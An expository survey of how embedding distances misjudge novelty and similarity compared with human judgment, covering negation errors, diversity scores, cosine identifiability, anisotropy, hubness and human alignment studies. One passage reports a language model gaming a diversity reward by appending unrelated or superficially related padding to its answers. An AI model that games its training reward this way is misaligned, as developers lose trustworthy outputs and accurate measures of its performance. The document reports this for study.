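# When learned embedding distances misjudge what is new to a human

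## What embedding distances measure and what people count as new

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a trained model uses to represent an image, a text or the state of an environment. Many methods in artificial intelligence judge novelty by the distance between embeddings. They count an item as new if it is far from everything that came before, and a set as varied if its members are far apart. These methods work on anything a model can turn into a vector, and no person has to look at the items. But they assume that distance between vectors reflects the differences people care about, and that assumption can fail in two directions.

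Embedding distance can make a question look new when only its wording has changed. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025) used a language model to rephrase database questions. The rewordings of "Return the grade that has the greatest number of high schoolers" included "Which grade has the largest number of students enrolled in it?" The similarity between the original and its rewordings was 0.60, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with an average of 0.81 for the whole dataset. Software that counts any question with a similarity below 0.80 as new would include these rewordings, although the same database query answers both questions.

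Embedding models can also make the opposite error, placing two sentences close together when one small word changes the meaning. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that human raters scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. One embedding model scored the paraphrase's similarity to the original at 0.82 and the negation's at 0.94. Of the nine models tested on this example, eight placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and one scored the two equally.

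The first error is false novelty, where items lie far apart in the embedding but a person regards them as the same in the respect that matters. The second is missed novelty, where items lie close together but a person sees an important difference.

Embedding distance can make a reversed instruction look less new than a restated one, because writers can reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but may change nearly every word when they restate it. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) compared reversals and restatements of 20 short texts under nine configurations of embedding models, and the restatement moved the embedding further in all 180 comparisons. The models do respond to meaning, however. When Frias matched the two kinds of edit for the number of words they shared with the original, the gap disappeared or changed direction, and reversal moved the embedding more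 in 29 of 36 comparisons. The test texts were few and had a single annotator. In ordinary use, though, edits are not matched for shared words. In one safety check that Frias audited, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.9608, well above the 0.60 threshold below which the check raised an alarm.

### From an item to a vector

A typical text model splits a sentence into short pieces, computes a vector for each piece that also depends on the other pieces, and merges these into one vector of fixed length, often a few hundred numbers. The information is in the vector's position relative to other vectors, and the individual numbers usually have no meaning anyone could name.

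Training determines those positions. In contrastive training, the usual method, developers supply matching pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it, along with items that do not match. Training then adjusts the model to move matching items closer together and the others farther apart. Two models trained differently can therefore differ in which texts they place close together, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) concludes that no single model suits every use.

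Developers can also use training to influence which sentences a model places close together. The *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) describes using a language model to paraphrase both halves of training pairs, so that sentences like "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse was chased by the cat" would have similar embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" come out as highly similar, and describes further training on contrasting triples of sentences to make models more sensitive to negation.

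A difference can also be present in the vector but have little effect on the distance. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined text embeddings from models that match captions to images. Adding "not" to a concept shifted its embedding by about 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts, so the embeddings did encode the word. The problem came from using overall similarity as a substitute for the logic of the sentence.

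### From vectors to scores

Cosine similarity is the most common comparison. For vectors **a** and **b** it is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Embedding distance usually means one minus this cosine. Some methods use straight-line distance instead, but for vectors of length 1 that equals √(2(1 − cos)), so both distances rank pairs identically.

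The same cosine similarity can mean different things in different models. For pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar, Cao found values mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, but between 0.6 and 1 for one family of models. Cosine similarity also depends on how much unchanged text surrounds a change. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two harmless words and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

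Deciding that something is new also requires a similarity cut-off. Semantic caches, which store answers and reuse them for similar requests, show how much the choice of cut-off matters. In *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026), the cut-off is 0.90, and "weather India" and "India weather forecast" score about 0.94, so the cache correctly treats them as one request. On a collection of short search queries, *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) reports that with a cut-off of 0.80, the cache answered 85.6% of requests with an error rate of 34.3%. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 lowered the error rate to 1.37%, but the cache then answered only 10.9% of requests. A stricter cut-off misses fewer real differences but treats more equivalent requests as new, and no setting eliminates both errors.

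A novelty score measures how far an item lies from a reference set of earlier items. The simplest version is the distance to the nearest neighbour, 1 − max cos(**x**, **r**) over all **r** in the reference set, so one close precedent is enough to give an item a low score. Other versions average the distance over several neighbours.

A diversity score describes a whole set. One such score, mean pairwise distance, averages 1 − cosine similarity over every pair in the set. *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025) uses it to measure the variety of a model's reasoning. There are many alternatives. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, implement 22 measures in one software tool.

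One of the most widely used is the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology. Ecologists turn the shares of each species in a population into an "effective number" of species: ten equally common species count as ten, and a population that one species dominates counts as little more than one. Items in a dataset come without species labels, so the Vendi Score works from their similarities:

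1. Fill an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every pair of items, with 1 for each item compared with itself.
2. Divide K by n and compute its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like species shares. Each gives the weight of one independent direction in which the items are spread.
3. Compute VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of those shares.

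The score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when every pair has similarity 0. For two items with cosine c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2, which makes the score easy to work by hand. At cosine 0 they are 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is log 2, and the score is 2. At cosine 0.8 they are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.325, and the score is about 1.38. The same arithmetic applies to the sentences above:

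| Two items | Cosine | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors at right angles | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.00 |
| High-school question and a rewording | 0.60 | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.65 |
| Worked example | 0.80 | 0.90, 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Polar bear sentence and its paraphrase | 0.82 | 0.91, 0.09 | 1.35 |
| Polar bear sentence and its negation | 0.94 | 0.97, 0.03 | 1.14 |
| Identical items | 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |

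A reader would say that the high-school pair holds one question and the negated pair holds two contradictory claims, yet the high-school pair is scored as more different. The error comes from the cosine similarities, since the formula correctly counts the differences they give it.

The formula does matter when the number of kinds grows. In a toy example with two, three and then four equally common kinds of item, Friedman and Dieng get Vendi Scores of 2, 3 and 4. Mean dissimilarity rises by less each time, from 0.50 to 0.67 to 0.75.

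### New to whom, in which respect, compared with what

People also use "new" in more than one sense. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes psychological novelty, where an idea is new to the person who has it, from historical novelty, where nobody is known to have had it before. Children often have ideas that have been in textbooks for years. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is still imaginative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

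A novelty score measures distance from a reference set, so it doesn't directly measure novelty in either sense. Whoever assembles the set determines which sense the score approximates. It approximates novelty for one user when the set is a log of what that user has read, and historical novelty when the set is a large archive, though anything missing from the archive is left out of the comparison.

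An item is also new only in some respect, or factor of variation, such as colour, topic or attack strategy. The choice of embedding model determines which respect the distance measures, sometimes without anyone having deliberately chosen it. Su and colleagues compared essays by people with essays by language models on the same prompts, and whether the machine essays were less varied depended on the respect compared. With an embedding model trained for meaning, the mean pairwise distances were 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the machine ones. With a model trained for writing style, they were 0.348 and 0.089.

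The Vendi Score and mean pairwise distance compare the items in a set only with each other, not with anything earlier. Ten famous proverbs on ten subjects could therefore score as highly diverse even though all of them are old, while ten near-copies of an unprecedented idea would score as barely diverse.

### Surprise, value and interest

*Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) distinguishes novelty from surprise. A piece of music may lie far from a reference corpus yet follow its own pattern so regularly that a listener can predict what comes next, while a piece in a familiar style may keep breaking expectations. Listeners may not make this distinction. The paper discusses an experiment by Salamanca and colleagues in which 43 people judged unfinished pieces, and their ratings of novelty and surprise were statistically indistinguishable. Rossignol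 and colleagues attribute this partly to the unfinished material and the single overall scale, and leave open whether novelty and surprise can be separated in practice. If they cannot, answers to "how novel is this?" may partly reflect surprise.

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the second condition to Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense". In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden lists several ways an idea can be valuable, including being interesting, useful, beautiful, simple or richly complex. A long string of random letters is almost certainly new to everyone and lies far from any sentence in a library, but few people would find it interesting. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using their score alongside a separate measure of quality.

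### Measuring with a score and optimising against it

People use embedding distances in four settings. In active learning, software chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next, often favouring those far from the examples it already has. Test-set designers use distance to pick a limited number of cases that should cover many kinds of input. In red teaming, where people or models attack a system to find its failures, a diversity score can reward attacks that differ from earlier ones. In exploration, an agent that learns by trial and error gets an extra reward for reaching states unlike those it has visited.

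Errors in the score matter more in some of these settings than in others. When a researcher only measures the diversity of a finished dataset, overestimates and underestimates may partly cancel. Errors matter more when someone picks the highest-scoring items from a pool, because this favours items whose scores are too high. They matter most when a model is trained to raise the score, because the model can change what it produces and will drift towards whatever raises the score most easily.

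Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, show this with a model that recommends a city to visit. After training for quality alone, the model named Tokyo in 97 of 100 answers. After training that also rewarded mean pairwise distance, it named New Orleans 48 times, Asheville 37 times, and Budapest or Barcelona the rest of the time. That is more variety than before, but much less than the score could suggest. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs (counting each item with itself) equals the squared length of the average vector. Mean distance is therefore highest when the vectors average to zero, and two opposed clusters can achieve that as well as a hundred different directions can. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the volume that the embeddings span, which falls towards zero if any two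 nearly coincide, the model named eleven cities, though Budapest still took 45 of the answers.

A better formula did not stop the model from exploiting the diversity reward in the same work's mathematics experiments. When the quality reward checked only the final answer, the model learned to solve the problem correctly and then append unrelated material, which pushed its embeddings apart. Chen and colleagues tried scaling the diversity reward by each response's similarity to the question, but the model then appended superficially related material, such as a problem about walking Bobby's dog after one about Bobby's lunch breaks. The padding did not appear when a separate model graded the entire response.

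*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives a reason to expect this kind of drift. Correct answers are rare on hard problems, so a reward for being different is much easier to earn than one for being correct. The paper's method caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct solutions. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards each response for its distance from the nearest of five others to the same prompt, if the response passes a quality threshold, and subtracts penalties for excessive length, switching language and formatting tricks. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 distinct shades, more than twice as many as the model it started from. A reader can check this difference without the embedding because it is a count of colours rather than a measure of distance.

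## Theoretical reasons why distance need not follow human difference

### The same predictions with different cosines

Training adjusts embeddings until a model predicts well, but many arrangements of vectors can give the same predictions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that cosine similarities can differ between those arrangements. They studied matrix factorization, which recommender systems use. It gives every user and item a vector, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors, which is the numerator of the cosine formula.

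Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two users have vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1). The first user's predicted interest is 2 + 1 = 3 for the first item and 2 − 1 = 1 for the second. The second user's predicted interest is 1 for the first item and 3 for the second. The cosine similarity between the two item vectors is 0.

Multiplying the first entry of each item vector by 3 and dividing the first entry of each user vector by 3 gives items (3, 1) and (3, −1) and users (2/3, 1) and (2/3, −1). Every prediction stays the same, because the 3 and the 1/3 cancel. But the cosine between the items is now (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. If the first item is the only precedent, the second item's novelty score falls from 1 to 0.2. Scaling by a factor s instead of 3 gives a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1.

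| Stretch | Item vectors | User vectors | Predictions | Cosine between items | Sum of all squared entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | (0.33, ±1) | (6, ±1) | 3 and 1 | −0.80 | 76.2 |
| 1 | (1, ±1) | (2, ±1) | 3 and 1 | 0 | 14.0 |
| √2 | (1.41, ±1) | (1.41, ±1) | 3 and 1 | 0.33 | 12.0 |
| 3 | (3, ±1) | (0.67, ±1) | 3 and 1 | 0.80 | 22.9 |

Whether training leaves this freedom depends on the penalty that developers add to keep a model's numbers small. Steck and colleagues analysed two common choices. One penalises only the product of the two matrices that the model learns. Stretching leaves the product alone, so all four rows of the table are equally good solutions. The other choice penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, which amounts to penalising the last column. That column has a single lowest point, at a stretch of √2, so the cosine is fixed at 0.33. (Rotating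 all the vectors together is still possible, but it changes no cosine.)

A unique cosine may still not be meaningful, because its value depends on which users are in the data. With users at (1, 1) and (1, −1), the penalty is lowest at a stretch of 1, and the cosine is 0 rather than 0.33. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the second objective gives the best similarities in practice. They also note that the first objective, which is equivalent to randomly hiding parts of the input during training, tends to predict unseen data better. The first objective also permits an extreme case in which every item has cosine 0 with every other item. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect similar problems in deep networks.

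Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the fault lies in how developers train the embeddings. If they hold every embedding at length 1 during training, as common contrastive methods do, the stretched solutions are no longer available. Scaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards doesn't help, since (3, 1) and (3, −1) keep their cosine of 0.8. Bouhsine's proof needs items that point in enough different directions. It fails for the two items above because any stretch leaves them equal in length, so both can then shrink to length 1. Adding a third item at (1, 0) rules the stretches out. The reply holds for large collections and covers many of the text and image embeddings in use. Some developers train with the dot product instead, which lets the model learn lengths as well as directions (*When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, 2026).

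The embeddings of language models and classifiers can vary in a related way. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known result about models that turn dot products into probabilities. If two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then one model's embeddings are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Such a transformation can stretch some axes more than others and so change cosines. In the experiments of *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), different models' embeddings came closer to being linear transformations of each other as models and datasets grew.

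Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close even when no linear transformation relates their embeddings. They also found substantial differences between the embeddings of some image classifiers that performed about equally well. In synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar embeddings, so the problem may shrink with scale.

Where in a model a vector is taken from also matters. A transformer's attention mechanism compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by dot product, so developers could transform all the queries and apply the compensating transformation to the keys without changing any output. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that angles between queries, or between keys, are not properties of what the model computes. The same transformation doesn't change the residual stream,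 the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, so the argument doesn't rule out meaningful angles there.

The ordinary angle is also only one way to compare embeddings. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a "causal inner product", which adjusts for correlations among a language model's output vectors so that concepts that can vary separately are roughly perpendicular.

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found that cosine can fail to reflect shared information in real models. They made vectors for the same sentence in different ways, such as averaging the vectors of its word pieces or using the vector of a special marker that stands for the whole sentence. In Electra and DeBERTa, these two vectors were almost at right angles but performed about equally well on a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks.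 In RoBERTa, they were close together but performed very differently. Novelty scores do not normally mix vectors made in different ways, so this is evidence of what cosine can miss more than of errors in any particular score.

### What training discards and what it magnifies

Even when training fixes the cosines, the training task still determines which differences they reflect. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) considers an encoder that compresses its input as far as its prediction task allows. It proves that the best such encoder keeps only the probabilities of the possible outcomes given the input, and discards every difference that doesn't change them. If two inputs both lead to three outcomes with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, they get the same embedding. Their distance is 0 however different they look to a person, so it misses any novelty the person would see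 in one after seeing the other.

Other objectives can have the opposite effect. *VJEPA* (2026) splits an input into signal that helps predict the future and nuisance detail that does not. A model that learns to predict the future can ignore the detail, but one that learns to reconstruct the whole input has to keep it. The reconstruction model can therefore create false novelty by placing two scenes far apart when they differ only in irrelevant detail.

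Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) show in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* that an embedding can't be used to detect new kinds of item that differ only in information it has discarded. Suppose that the expressions in a set of face photographs are independent of the people's identities, and that the training task is only to identify the person. The most compressed embedding that solves this task contains no information about expression, so no score computed from it can detect a new expression. This is true even if the training photographs include only certain expressions, because expression still carries no information about identity.

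Real features are rarely fully independent, so Yang and colleagues also ran experiments. They set aside a random quarter of the classes in each of three image collections as new, and trained networks on the rest without labels. One of their novelty scores was the distance from a test image to a near neighbour among the training images. They measured how often a new image scored higher than a familiar one, where guessing gives 50%. With SimCLR, a contrastive training method, the results were 52.0% for facial expressions, 52.5% for car models and 61.1% for dishes of food. A classifier trained with labels, scored by its own confidence, reached 70.8%, 69.2% and 78.8%. SimCLR-based detection did well when the new images came from a different dataset, so the failure concerns new classes that closely resemble the old ones.

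In practice, models don't always discard information they don't need. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has discarded unused information. If an unneeded detail is added to an embedding as an extra entry and the predictor ignores it, the predictions stay the same. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which giving a classifier a wider embedding made information outside its training objective easier to recover. The argument that models discard unneeded information is strongest for tightly compressed embeddings.

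A network can also learn a feature that has little effect on the distances between its embeddings. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary digits. The networks learned to report both an easy feature, the value of one digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd, with perfect accuracy. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that, in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation among the vectors and the hard one for only about 5%.

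That gap carries over to distances. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen vectors is twice their total variance, so a feature that accounts for half of the variance also accounts for half of the average squared distance. Switching the easy feature moves the average vector about three times as far as switching the hard one (the square root of 50/5). The distance would therefore mostly track the easy feature, even for a person who cared equally about both.

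The order of learning explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, though the easy feature still dominated. Features that were more common in the training data also accounted for more of the variation. The researchers found similar biases in transformers and image networks, but some combinations of architecture and task weakened or reversed them.

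Developers partly control which features a model learns. Contrastive training on images typically trains a model to match two altered copies of the same photograph. If both copies keep the original colours, the model can match them by colour alone and learn little about the object. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) describes how randomly shifting the colours prevents this. But the shift also makes colour less useful for matching, so an embedding that distinguishes objects well may be poor at detecting a new colour. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) found that adjustments that improved how well a model represented one feature often weakened how well it represented another.

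### Distances in spaces with many dimensions

The shape of the embedding space may cause some distortions. If an embedding's hundreds or thousands of entries were independent random numbers, the squared distance between two embeddings would be a sum of many independent terms, and such sums vary little relative to their average. For entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, the standard deviation of the distance is about 1/√(2d) of its mean, where d is the number of entries. That is 16% with 20 entries but only 2.6% with 768. This effect, called distance concentration, gives every item nearly the same novelty score, so small accidental changes can reorder the ranking.

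*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same pattern for Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data, and treats it as an intrinsic property of high-dimensional geometry. But having many dimensions is not enough to cause it. If each vector repeated a single number in all its entries, distances would be as spread out with 768 entries as with one.

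Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, set out the general condition from earlier work by Beyer and colleagues and by Durrant and Kabán. If the variance of the distances divided by the square of their mean falls towards zero as dimensions are added, the nearest and farthest items become almost equally far away. Otherwise, they stay distinguishable, given a large enough collection. Trained embeddings have structure that random numbers lack. With 768 independent entries, most cosines would lie within 0.04 of zero, but the values Cao found for very dissimilar pairs were far more spread out.

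Those values are also well above zero, which suggests that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found this in almost every layer of three early language models.

A component shared by all embeddings can make unrelated items look similar. Suppose that every embedding is the sum of a shared vector of length 2 and an individual vector of length 1 at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two items have cosine c, the full embeddings have cosine (4 + c)/5. Unrelated items (c = 0) then have a cosine of 0.8, and opposite items (c = −1) have a cosine of 0.6. The shared vector lowers the Vendi Score of two unrelated items from 2 to 1.38, and a nearest-neighbour novelty score based on cosine distance cannot exceed 0.4.

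In this example the ranking of pairs stays the same, and subtracting the average vector from every embedding restores the original cosines. The ranking can change if some items have more of the shared part than others. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier findings that the directions shared by word embeddings encode a word's frequency more than its meaning. If so, rare wording could be mistaken for novelty. Among the six recent language models the paper compared, GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic. A cut-off chosen for one model may therefore be useless for another.

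Anisotropy mainly makes cosine unreliable as an absolute measure of difference. It doesn't show that an embedding is bad. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) cites evidence that embeddings are evenly spread within local regions, and that much of the overall unevenness in BERT, an early language model, involves two entries that are large in almost every vector. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that making embeddings less evenly spread improved performance on later tasks. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests this may be because crowding into a few directions is a useful form of compression.

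Hubness affects nearest-neighbour scores more directly. A hub is among the nearest neighbours of many other items, even unrelated ones, while an antihub is among the nearest neighbours of none. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain hubs using random vectors drawn from a bell curve. In many dimensions, two such vectors are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared lengths. A slightly shorter vector is therefore slightly closer to all the others. More generally, an item's nearest neighbours tend to lie in the direction where the data are denser, so items in dense regions become neighbours of many others. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no denser direction and produce no hubs. Scaling real embeddings to length 1 puts them on a sphere but does not spread them evenly, and Salvy and colleagues found that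 it did not remove the hubs.

A hub in the reference set can lower the novelty score of an unrelated item that happens to lie near it. Conversely, an antihub may not affect the score of an item that loosely restates it, even though it is the true precedent, because the restatement could lie closer to some hub. An exact copy would still be at distance 0 from the antihub.

Salvy and colleagues showed an extreme case of this with artificial data. Their real and generated samples occupied entirely separate regions, so measures of realism and coverage should all have been 0, but in high dimensions every standard measure was above 0. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) found high hubness in text embeddings too, even from models trained on large amounts of data. One remedy divides each distance by the typical distance from the two items to their own neighbours, which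 makes a hub's closeness count for less. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) cautions that researchers have rarely asked whether hubs are always a nuisance. A cliché, for example, may be a hub because it really does resemble many other sentences.

### Similar in which respect?

A single cosine adds many kinds of similarity together. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) broke down the similarity of 0.485 between the word embeddings of "ultraviolet" and "light". They rotated the space so that many of its axes had recognisable themes, then calculated how much each axis contributed. An axis about the spectrum contributed 0.296, one about chemistry 0.030 and one about boxing 0.014. Someone interested only in chemistry would want a different number, but the ordinary cosine combines the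 axes in the same way for everyone.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing unless we specify in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. An onlooker may compare the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about destination and ownership.

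Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling theorem", from the 1960s, shows that we can't avoid choosing which properties to count by counting them all, because every pair of things then shares the same number. Take two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C, and treat a property as the set of birds that have it. Three birds allow eight such sets, from the empty one to all three. The two swans share two properties, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. Swan A and the duckling also share two, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. By this count, a swan is as similar to the duckling as to the other swan. With n items, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

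The theorem counts an artificial property such as "is A or C" the same as "is white", which nobody does in practice. A useful measure of similarity must therefore weight some properties more than others, and counting shared properties cannot determine those weights. In an embedding, training determines how much each property counts, so there is no neutral distance for the embedding to approximate.

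Amos Tversky raised a different objection in *Features of Similarity* (1977), which questioned whether human similarity behaves like a distance at all. A distance is the same in both directions. But when Tversky asked 69 people which of two phrases they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only three chose the reverse. Tversky proposed that people compare sets of features:

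s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here f measures the importance of a set of features. The first term covers what a and b share, and the others cover what only a or only b has. If people attend more to the subject of the comparison, α is larger than β. Suppose that two countries' shared features count for 5, the features only the less prominent country has count for 1, and the features only the more prominent country has count for 4, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The less prominent country's similarity to the more prominent one is then 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.4 and the reverse similarity is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 1.6, whereas cosine similarity would be the same in both directions.

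Tversky also found that judged similarity depends on the alternatives. People chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Tversky argued that the first set led people to group the countries by politics and the second by geography.

Some of the shift could have occurred because Norway would draw choices from Sweden under any theory. But if each person had one fixed ranking, only people who would pick Hungary or Poland from the first set could pick Hungary from the second, and that group made up 51%. The observed share was 60%, although different people saw the two sets, so chance may account for some of the excess.

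Roger Shepard's *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987) gives psychologists who favour geometric models a good reply. Shepard placed stimuli in a space derived from the responses of people or animals, and found that the tendency to treat one stimulus like another fell roughly exponentially with the distance between them. This held for colours and sounds, and for both people and pigeons.

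Robert Nosofsky had already shown how such a space could handle context, in *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship* (1986). Nosofsky's model gives each dimension k a weight wₖ that reflects how much attention it receives:

d(i, j) = √(Σₖ wₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²)

Suppose one figure differs from a target by one unit of size, and another differs from it by one unit of angle. With weights of 0.8 on size and 0.2 on angle, their distances from the target are 0.89 and 0.45. Swapping the weights makes the first figure the closer one, although the figures themselves haven't changed. In Nosofsky's experiment, two observers learned to identify 16 semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, and then sorted the same figures into categories in several ways. A space built from their identification errors predicted the sorting well, once the weights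 could change with the categories. Nosofsky later argued that many asymmetries like Tversky's could reflect biases towards particular items, which a geometric model can include as an extra term.

Vectors can represent human similarity well, but Shepard and Nosofsky derived their spaces from the responses they wanted to explain, and Nosofsky's weights changed with the task. A pretrained embedding gets its space from a training task, and users usually apply the same distance whatever they are comparing. A mismatch with human judgment is therefore always possible, and we should expect one when people care about something the training task did not require. The size of the mismatch in practice has to be measured empirically.

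## Human similarity judgments compared with model distances

Researchers test how closely embedding distances follow human judgment by giving people and models the same items to compare. In a common test, the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two, which implies that they find the remaining two the most similar pair. They don't have to rate similarity with a number, so it doesn't matter if they would use a rating scale differently.

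A model's odd one out is the item left over when the two with the highest cosine similarity are paired. If the similarities are 0.7 for a cat and a dog, 0.3 for the cat and a candelabra, and 0.2 for the dog and the candelabra, the odd one out is the candelabra. A nearest-neighbour novelty score picks the same item. Scoring each item as one minus the similarity to its nearest neighbour gives 0.3 for the cat, 0.3 for the dog and 0.7 for the candelabra. The two methods agree on any triplet, because both members of the closest pair have a neighbour at least as close as any the third item has. The task therefore tests a novelty score on the smallest possible scale. Only the order of the similarities counts, so a model whose cosines are all high isn't penalised.

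Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, ran this test on a wide range of image models. The human answers were about pictures from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object. Martin Hebart and colleagues had earlier gathered 1.46 million answers by showing 5,301 online workers three pictures at a time. Random guesses would match a third of these answers.

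No model could match every human answer, because people disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out. The choice is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling, the best score a model could reach given this disagreement, by collecting 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. If 15 of the 25 people choose the table, a model can match at most 60% of the answers to that triplet, by choosing the table too. Over all 1,000 triplets, the best possible score was about 67%. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing, which scores about 33%, and the ceiling.

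### What predicts agreement with people

Across the models, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, hardly predicted agreement with human similarity judgments on THINGS (the correlation was 0.099). Larger models agreed with people no more than smaller ones did, and the type of network made little difference.

The training method and the training data mattered more. Two contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, matched human judgments better than three methods that pull matching pictures together without pushing others apart, even though those three produced better ImageNet classifiers. Models trained on captioned pictures, or on collections much larger and more varied than ImageNet, also tended to do better. Muttenthaler and colleagues saw similar patterns in two other sets of judgments, which people made by arranging pictures on a screen with similar ones close together.

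Training on more captioned images did not seem to close the gap. Models trained on collections of 400 million to 6.6 billion captioned images all scored between 60% and 61.5%, even after the researchers refitted the embeddings to human answers. Vectors fitted directly to the human answers, without an image model, reached about 64%.

On triplets where people should be nearly unanimous, the models trained on captions made almost no errors, even before refitting, while models trained on ImageNet still made many. Most of the better models' errors must therefore have been on triplets that divide people too. Agreement between the models and people was good for food and animals but weak for sports equipment and objects associated with royalty, so a novelty score could work well for one part of a collection and badly for another.

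Some of the disagreement may come from the odd-one-out task. A model's similarity for two pictures stays the same whatever the third picture shows, while people may change their criterion depending on the third, as they did when comparing countries in Tversky's work. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports better agreement when the comparison takes context into account. People in the THINGS experiment also had to decide in which respect to compare the pictures, whereas *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) uses odd-one-out judgments about one named aspect at a time.

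### Broad categories and fine distinctions

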